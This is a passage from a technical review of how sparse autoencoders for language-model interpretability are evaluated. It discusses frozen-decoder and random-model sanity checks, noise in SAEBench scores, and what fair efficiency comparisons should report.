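A score supports a claim about features only if an SAE that has not learned the features would score much lower. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents trained on 500 million tokens. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

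1. The decoder keeps its random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
2. The encoder keeps its random starting values.
3. The decoder learns, but each direction has to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start, an angle of about 37°. This is the soft-frozen decoder.

The best restricted versions scored slightly lower than the ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

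A soft-frozen decoder is not really random, though, because a direction that has moved 37° can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, and the encoder is unconstrained. SAEs with a fully frozen decoder or encoder did worse on most measures. At an L0 of 160, they explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, respectively, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen SAE and 85% for an ordinary JumpReLU SAE. On RAVEL, BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 normally and 0.57 to 0.63 when one matrix was frozen.

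Restricting the decoder hardly changed sparse probing scores. With a fully frozen decoder, a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225, the same as the ordinary SAE. The researchers suggest this is because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match any concept by chance.

Freezing the decoder removes one of the six computations in a dense training step and three-eighths of the memory for weights, gradients and running averages. It would be an excellent efficiency method if sparse probing were the only measure, but the drop in explained variance shows that the dictionary loses much of its quality.

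Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the subject model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. On the larger models, the latents from random copies scored about as well as those from trained models. The gap was clearer on the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

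The scores fell to about chance in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared. Scoring above chance therefore requires words to have a consistent representation, but it does not require the model to have learned anything about them.

A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe. The activations of a random network still carry information about which word it received, so its latents can be easy to describe too. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models fired on fewer different tokens than latents from trained models. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The random models did not show this pattern. A cheaper training method could therefore lose the abstract latents without lowering its interpretability score.

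### Noise larger than the effects

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured noise by running each SAEBench test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The table's last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that would be statistically reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
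| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average of both parts | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, success of the intended change | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The 0.03 gap between ordinary and restricted SAEs on the five-dataset probing test is too small to detect with a single run of each. The 113-dataset version of the test is much more precise.

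Besides being noisy, SCR and TPP can rank worse SAEs above better ones. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would have scored best. On artificial data, a dictionary made of the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP at its standard setting did not correlate with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones, while sparse probing tracked this fairly well. These failures weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, whose lead came partly from SCR and TPP, but the audit did not cover absorption, where their advantage was largest.

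The tests also often failed to separate similar SAEs. The audit compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the other scores, the best SAE was different for each seed. Most efficiency papers also compare closely related methods, and they often train each one only once.

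The same limit may explain why Goodfire's probing scores stayed flat across widths and training lengths. The scores of its twelve SAEs differed by at most 0.0171, less than the smallest difference the benchmark could detect, 0.0284. The largest run used 128 times the arithmetic of the smallest, so a researcher who judged quality by probing alone could save 99% of the compute with no detectable loss. On Goodfire's test of unusually large activations, however, the same SAEs differed by a factor of up to 690.

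### What a fair efficiency comparison must report

A comparison should give the width, tokens, FLOPs per token and measured L0 of every SAE. Readers can then compare methods with any of these held fixed, and check whether a method that performs better at matched FLOPs also does so at matched width. The width should count only live latents that are not near-duplicates of others, because dead and repeated latents make a dictionary look larger than it is. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training at several L0 levels between 20 and 200, since a method that leads at one level may not lead at another.

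Papers that report reconstruction error should state how the researchers normalised the activations and which tokens they left out. They should also report the error outside the first principal component. Delisle and Tan estimated that component from 50,000 activations, so the extra figure takes little compute. Papers that report loss recovered should include the added loss and the model's normal loss, because the percentage depends heavily on the loss under zero-ablation.

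A claim that a cheaper method does not harm the latents requires a test that could have detected the harm. Training with several seeds shows how large a difference must be to exceed random variation, and a frozen decoder shows how well an SAE can score without learning its directions. If the frozen version scores as well as the ordinary SAE, an equal score for the cheaper method is no evidence that its features are as good. The 113-dataset probing test and the averaged RAVEL score are the most precise of the audited tests, but a method that changes how features are divided among latents, such as routing or nesting, also needs a test for absorption and duplicates.

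When the measures rank methods differently, the choice between them should depend on the intended use. Someone who runs the subject model on the reconstructions, for instance to trace circuits, needs them to add little loss. Someone who uses single latents to detect concepts can accept a larger added loss but not much absorption, which would make those latents miss cases.

These checks take a lot of compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. Training three seeds each of a new method, its baseline and a frozen version would take 108 GPU-hours at one L0 and 540 at five. A small group could repeat seeds at only one L0, as that study did. Tests on artificial data take less compute because they need no activations from a language model, and researchers can count directly how many true features a method recovers. But the results may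 not carry over to language models, whose true features nobody knows.
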